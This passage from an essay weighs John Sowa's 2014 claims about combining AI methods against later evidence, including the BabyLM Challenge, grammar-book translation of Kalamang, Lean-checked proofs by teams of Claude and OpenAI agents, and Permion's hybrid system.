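LLMs are far better than a three-year-old at written language tasks, such as translating a news article into Estonian or persuading a debate champion to change an opinion. The comparison is less one-sided for spoken language about the child's surroundings, such as "put the cup behind the big chair", which the tests in this section do not measure.

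LLMs still learn language more slowly than children, measured by the number of words they need. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can acquire language from less than 100 million words, while LLMs typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The gap is wider for Sowa's example, a three-year-old, because 100 million words is closer to what a child has heard by adolescence. By common estimates, children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so a three-year-old would have heard 6 to 21 million. The low end of Warstadt and colleagues' range for LLMs, 100 billion words, is about 5,000 times the higher of those figures.

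The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to narrow this gap. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) set training limits of 10 million and 100 million words and supply texts modelled partly on what children hear. They score the trained models on grammar and language understanding. In a typical grammar test, the model sees two nearly identical sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and should assign the correct one a higher probability.

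The first round drew more than 30 entries. The winning models outscored some trained on trillions of words, which shows that much of the usual training data is unnecessary for these tests. Many teams tried to imitate how children learn by giving their models easy material first, but this mostly failed.

For the second round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) allowed teams to assemble their own texts within the same limits. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the best entry combined two standard training methods, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. In a separate track for models that learn from both pictures and text, no team beat the organisers' baseline. This is a little surprising, since a natural explanation for the child's advantage is that children see what people are talking about. Entries that used more computation tended to do better.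 A model can go over the same small text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once, so a word limit alone does not make the two learners equal.

The 10-million-word limit is the fairest match for a three-year-old, but choosing the better of two sentences is much narrower than what the child does, which includes asking for things, telling small stories and understanding a new word after hearing it a few times. Sowa was right about how quickly children learn, and LLMs still learn more slowly. But learning speed has proved a poor guide to how well a machine can eventually use language, because developers could make up for slow learning with enormous amounts of text.

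### Learning from books and questions

Sowa wanted systems that could learn specialised applications "by reading books and asking questions". The closest thing to a direct test of learning by reading uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the Internet. An LLM cannot have learned much Kalamang in training, so to translate it, the model must use the material the researchers give it.

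Tanzer and colleagues (2023) introduced this test, Machine Translation from One Book, in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. They gave LLMs a Kalamang word list, a few hundred translated sentences, and material from a field linguist's grammar of the language, then asked them to translate new sentences. One of the researchers studied the same material and took the same test. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 using chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a correct one.

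| Direction | Best LLM (2023) | Human learner |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

The models of 2023 could take in only part of the book at once. A few months later, Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in all of it, and Google reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. This looked like what Sowa had asked for, a machine that could study a textbook and then apply it.

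In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the book's grammatical explanations from its translated example sentences to find out what the models were using. Almost all the improvement came from the examples. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani, and got comparable results by training a small conventional translation model on the example sentences alone. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

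A person who reads that adjectives follow nouns can apply the rule to every noun in the dictionary, but the models seem to have relied mostly on resemblance to sentences they had seen. That is still learning from a book, and people learn from examples too, but it is weaker evidence of understanding an explanation than the first results suggested. The models in these studies are now at least two years old, and current ones may make better use of the rules. The task is also narrow, since translating isolated sentences is a small part of what someone would need to learn to work as, say, an insurance adjuster.

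Asking questions requires a system to notice what it does not know. Zouhar and colleagues ran a relevant experiment with their collection of difficult translations. Without help, a group of LLMs satisfied all the rules for about 7% of the texts on average. When the researchers showed them the rules, the LLMs succeeded on 90%. Some of this improvement is trivial, because a rule may give away the answer, for example that "babka" in this text means a pastry. But when the LLMs had to work out what a good translation must get right and write their own rules before translating, they succeeded on only 13%. They rarely recognised which information was missing, although they could use it once they had it.

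Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested more directly whether models can choose the right question in *QuestBench*. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model must pick from a list the question that would supply it. Leading models of early 2025 did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only about 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Choosing from a list is easier than what Sowa had in mind, since a system learning a new job must also realise that it needs to ask. These experiments suggest that LLMs had made more progress in learning from books than in asking questions.

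## How today's strongest systems are built: one learned method or many

Sowa expected success to come from frameworks in which many different methods cooperate. The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that exploit growing computer power eventually do better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

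Sowa thought Deep Blue did little for AI research. Sutton treats it as central evidence because fast search beat programs built on human understanding of chess. But Deep Blue's builders also gave it a good deal of chess knowledge, so it is a less clear example than Sutton suggests. Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, rather than recommending a single algorithm. He disagrees with researchers like Sowa mainly about where a machine's knowledge should come from. He wants machines to discover the knowledge that Sowa's field writes down for them.

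### One architecture for many tasks

In September 2014, the month Sowa's essay appeared, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio released a paper on translation that introduced a technique now called attention. Earlier neural translators squeezed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. The new network kept a separate list for every source word, and before writing each word of the translation it took a weighted average of them:

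```
a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + ... + e^(s_n))
c   = a_1*h_1 + a_2*h_2 + ... + a_n*h_n
```

Here h_j is the list for source word j, and s_j is a score for how relevant that word is to the next word of the translation. The first line turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and c is the resulting blend. Suppose the network is translating "the black cat" into French and is about to write "noir". If the scores for the three English words are 0, 3 and 1, about 84% of the blend comes from "black". The network learns how to score words from translated sentences, without being given a rule that French adjectives usually follow their nouns.

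In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues at Google built the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout and can process all the words of a passage at once during training. Attention also works on items other than words. Within a few years researchers were using transformers on patches of images, sound recordings and computer code, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used attention to predict the shapes of proteins. A single LLM can now translate, recognize images and answer questions. In 2014 each of these tasks had its own tools, and Watson needed more than fifty scoring programs for quiz questions alone.

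This is strong evidence against Sowa's view that success requires a framework for combining any number of methods. It also weakens his claim that existing technology was sufficient, because attention was missing from the technology of the previous sixty years. Attention was arguably no great breakthrough, since neural networks and the standard way of training them were decades old and the new part fits in two lines. Nobody has built a comparable system from the older components alone, though the success of transformers doesn't prove that they could never have worked.

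### What a proof checker adds

The best evidence for combining methods comes from mathematics. An LLM can write a long proof that looks right and has one false line in it. A proof checker catches the false line, because it accepts a step only if the step follows from the rules of logic. Here is a tiny theorem in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
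```

The theorem states that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. Here h is a proof of "p and q", h.1 is its first half, and h.2 is its second. The proof combines the halves in reverse order. If h.1 came first, Lean would reject the proof, because h.1 proves p and the first half of the new proof must prove q.

Google DeepMind used Lean in July 2024 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. People first translated the problems into formal language. One system, AlphaProof, then searched for proofs in Lean, guided by a neural network. Another, AlphaGeometry 2, paired a language model with a symbolic program for geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days.

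A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tried the new Olympiad problems with an LLM that worked in ordinary language, without a proof checker. Both solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. This fits Sutton's view, but it isn't a clean test of formal proof because the 2025 models were also a year newer. People also had to grade the answers. The contest's official coordinators graded Google DeepMind's, while OpenAI, which ran its model independently on the published problems, had former medallists grade its answers. Human grading is feasible for six school problems but slow for research.

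Proof checkers came back into use once the problems became harder. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents (copies of an LLM that act through tools) settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for some 90 years. They proved that a smooth fluid under a smooth outside force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the Internet and send messages to one another. Staff asked some groups to prove the claim and others to disprove it, and used OpenAI's coding tool to pass useful ideas between groups.

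The agents had their proof after about 88 hours, before a formal version existed. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it, which made the result certain.

In other projects the checker seems to help with discovery too. Anthropic reports that its Claude models often formalise parts of a proof while working on new mathematics, and appear to use these to test their ideas, much as they use numerical simulations. Anthropic formed this impression from watching the models and did not measure how much worse they do without Lean.

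### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows in more detail what the parts of such a system do. The theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians had expected that translating the proof into a form a computer could check would take years, because a published proof leaves out obvious steps and relies on centuries of earlier work.

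In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. Their first attempts had failed because, after some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab that links mathematical statements in a single tree (DAPLab, 2026). An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and any other agent could look up which pieces were ready to prove.

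The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows the agents correcting each other. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent was relying on a false claim about the denominators in a family of series. Another pointed out the error, and the first worked through an example, agreed and dropped its plan. Human staff occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

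Prove2Me looks like good evidence for Sowa, since the same kind of agent failed without a suitable framework and succeeded with one. But Anthropic soon repeated the job without it. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, gave 1,000 agents only general-purpose tools:

| Part | Method | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of Claude | neural network | divide the work, find proofs and write them in Lean |
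| Lean | symbolic | accept or reject each proof |
| Mathlib | library of formal mathematics | supply theorems to build on |
| Postgres | ordinary database | record who is doing what, notes and finished work |
| Git | version control | hold the shared proof |

One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The researchers told the lead to split up the problem and told the helpers to ask the lead when a task was unclear. They otherwise left the team to organise itself. The team finished in 28.7 hours. The proof was one-seventh the length of the original, and the agents used a third as much text to produce it.

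The second team ran a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas the first team had already proved. These advantages make the two runs hard to compare, but the result suggests that a better model needs less help from its framework. The shared database resembles the message board in Sowa's design. However, Sowa designed his board for programs that had no information about each other's methods, while nearly all the users of this database were identical.

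Sutton's lesson doesn't fit perfectly either. Both proofs rely on Mathlib, a large store of knowledge that people wrote down in logic, largely by hand. Sutton expects this kind of work to lose out, but here it was indispensable. That may change soon, since the first team alone wrote more than five times as much Lean as Mathlib contains.

### Many copies are not many methods

A thousand copies of Claude can do more work on a problem and check each other's results, but they don't add a new method. They learned from the same data and are likely to share blind spots. The Fermat project combined two different methods, Claude and Lean, and a single copy of Claude with Lean would have had both. The extra copies made the work faster. They did the same in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, where Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code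 into machine instructions. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system, at a cost of $20,000.

Teams of agents do less well when nobody is in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived equals with separate goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated users who shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

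Some remedies were simple. Agents that shared a budget did better with a leader and clearly stated priorities, and many failed orders succeeded once agents had to read their messages before ordering food. Majumdar and Sowa had expected this kind of trouble in 2009, and Majumdar's company-style hierarchy somewhat resembles Anthropic's lead agent with 999 helpers. The experiments also show a drawback of Minsky's competing processes, since a single agent with everybody's requests doesn't need to negotiate.

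A society of mind may also develop inside a single model. Reasoning models are LLMs that developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that these models improve by imitating a conversation between several points of view. In its experiments, models rewarded only for correct answers became more conversational in their reasoning. Models first trained on dialogues then improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

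If this is right, Minsky was closer to the truth than Sowa's reading of him. The competing voices exist, but training produced them within one network, and no engineer had to specify the messages between them. Because they share a network, however, they may differ much less than a parser differs from a theorem prover. And the dialogue might help only because it makes the model reconsider its first answer.

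### Sowa on language models

Sowa has adjusted his position since LLMs became widely used. In *Evaluating and Reasoning with and about GPT* (2023), he and Majumdar called the methods of LLMs "purely verbal" because the models connect to the world only through text that people have written. They concluded that LLMs must work alongside other kinds of AI. In *Without Ontology LLMs are Clueless* (2024), Sowa described LLMs as excellent for translation and useful for search, but unreliable when they generate something new. He argued that whatever they produce is a hypothesis, and that an ontology of the subject is the basis for testing it. Even 99% accuracy is too low for some purposes, since nobody would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

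This is a reasonable position, and the use of Lean in mathematics supports it. His example is less convincing. A lawyer used an LLM to look for precedents, and it made up a case. An ontology of law might specify that every case has a court, a date and two parties, but a plausible fake would have all of these. Catching the error requires a register of real cases. Mathematics suits Sowa's method unusually well because a checker can establish the truth of a theorem from a few axioms, whereas facts about courts or aircraft have to come from outside sources.

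"I actually love LLM technology for what it can do," Sowa wrote in a mailing-list apology in November 2024, after other members had complained about his warnings. A year later, in *The AI Bubble* (2025), he predicted that investors in LLMs would sooner or later "go belly up" because developers were not doing the necessary deduction and testing. In another 2025 discussion, he wrote that the best hybrid systems came from developers who had built symbolic AI long before LLMs. This only partly fits the mathematics of 2026. Specialists in formal logic created Lean, but companies built around LLMs put it to use.

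In *Reasoning Beats Pattern Matching* (June 2026), Majumdar and Sowa describe reasoning as a cycle of four steps: guess a hypothesis, deduce what follows from it, evaluate the options, and add the result to what one already knows. They write that an LLM can make the guesses but cannot do the deduction and evaluation unless it finds a suitable cycle somewhere on the web.

They may mean that an LLM needs a worked solution to the problem, or to one similar enough to adapt. The Fermat project is consistent with that reading. The agents in the second run had no Internet access, but Wiles's proof has been in print since 1995, and Claude's training data would have included accounts of it. The Navier–Stokes proof contradicts that reading, because OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the web, but nobody had published a solution they could adapt.

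There is a dispute over that proof. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The pair had solved a related problem. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw their work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* called the result "massive" but "not without controversy". Even if some of their ideas reached the model, this would not support the claim about the web, since their work was unpublished and concerned a different equation.

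Majumdar and Sowa could instead mean that LLMs learn the general habit of guessing, deducing and checking from human writing. The habit probably does start there, although the experiments on societies of thought suggest that rewards then strengthen it. But human mathematicians also learn to reason from teachers and books. Read this way, the claim describes where LLMs get their ability to reason and implies no limit on what they can do with it.

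Sowa makes a better argument in *Ontology Summit talk by Majumdar and Sowa* (2026), a discussion from that August. He wrote that LLMs work by probability and can never guarantee complete precision, so symbolic methods must verify any mathematics that has to be exact. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both used symbolic methods to verify mathematics. Sowa also complained in June that LLMs need a huge amount of search, and OpenAI's agents generated about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in reaching their Navier–Stokes proof.

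### Permion

Sowa has a stake in this argument. He is a Fellow of Permion, where Majumdar is chief executive, and calls it "our Permion company". Its system continues the work of VivoMind. It still reasons with conceptual graphs, but now uses LLMs to translate between the graphs and ordinary language. This is a significant change from 2014, when Sowa thought the existing technology was sufficient. In a revised abstract posted in reply to Baclawski's *John Sowa and Arun Majumdar at the Ontology Summit* (2026), Sowa says that LLMs have "created a revolution" in language processing and that language was much harder to process with the older methods.

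Majumdar demonstrated the system on 3 June 2026. The fullest description is a review by James Lee Stakelum, which Sowa reposted in August and called "quite accurate". On a 2021 MacBook Pro, the program took in 100 web documents, ranked them and selected the relevant ones. Twelve LLM agents then worked at the same time on parts of a threat assessment, under the control of a logic engine. If an agent could not answer a question, it was supposed to leave the answer out rather than guess. Stakelum gives the speed as 9,000 tokens a second and says that the laptop had no GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs LLMs. (The processor he names has one built in, so he presumably means no separate one.)

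If the demonstration worked as described, it is close to what the 2014 essay recommends, because it combines different methods controlled by a symbolic program. It also uses few resources, which matters to Sowa, who objects to the electricity and water that large data centres consume. But Stakelum did not measure accuracy, and he was promoting his own framework, which he suggests Permion should adopt. He also notes that the structure of the system's logic does not distinguish verified facts from guesses, so its refusal to guess depends on a policy that somebody has to set correctly.

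Sowa also cites an award as evidence. In *AI Grand Challenge Awards* (2026), he announced that Permion had won a prize in a challenge for the G7 countries and the European Union, and he later wrote that it had beaten "all the big guys" as the only American winner. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding* (2026), a panel of AI experts chose seven proposals from more than 100 submissions, and each winner could receive up to $10,000 for further development. That is a respectable result for a small company, but the Secretariat's announcement includes no test scores and no comparison with large laboratories' systems.

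In *Revolution in AI software* (2026), Sowa also claimed that Permion's systems surpass the largest LLMs, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek was doing something similar with symbolic methods. He gave no figures for Permion. The article he quoted was about DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that its developers trained with rewards, so it is a poor example of symbolic AI. Another member of the list pointed out that the article was more than a year old.

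Permion could settle much of this with a fairly simple experiment. It could give the same twelve LLMs the same 100 documents with the logic engine switched off, then have analysts count the errors in both reports without knowing which was which.
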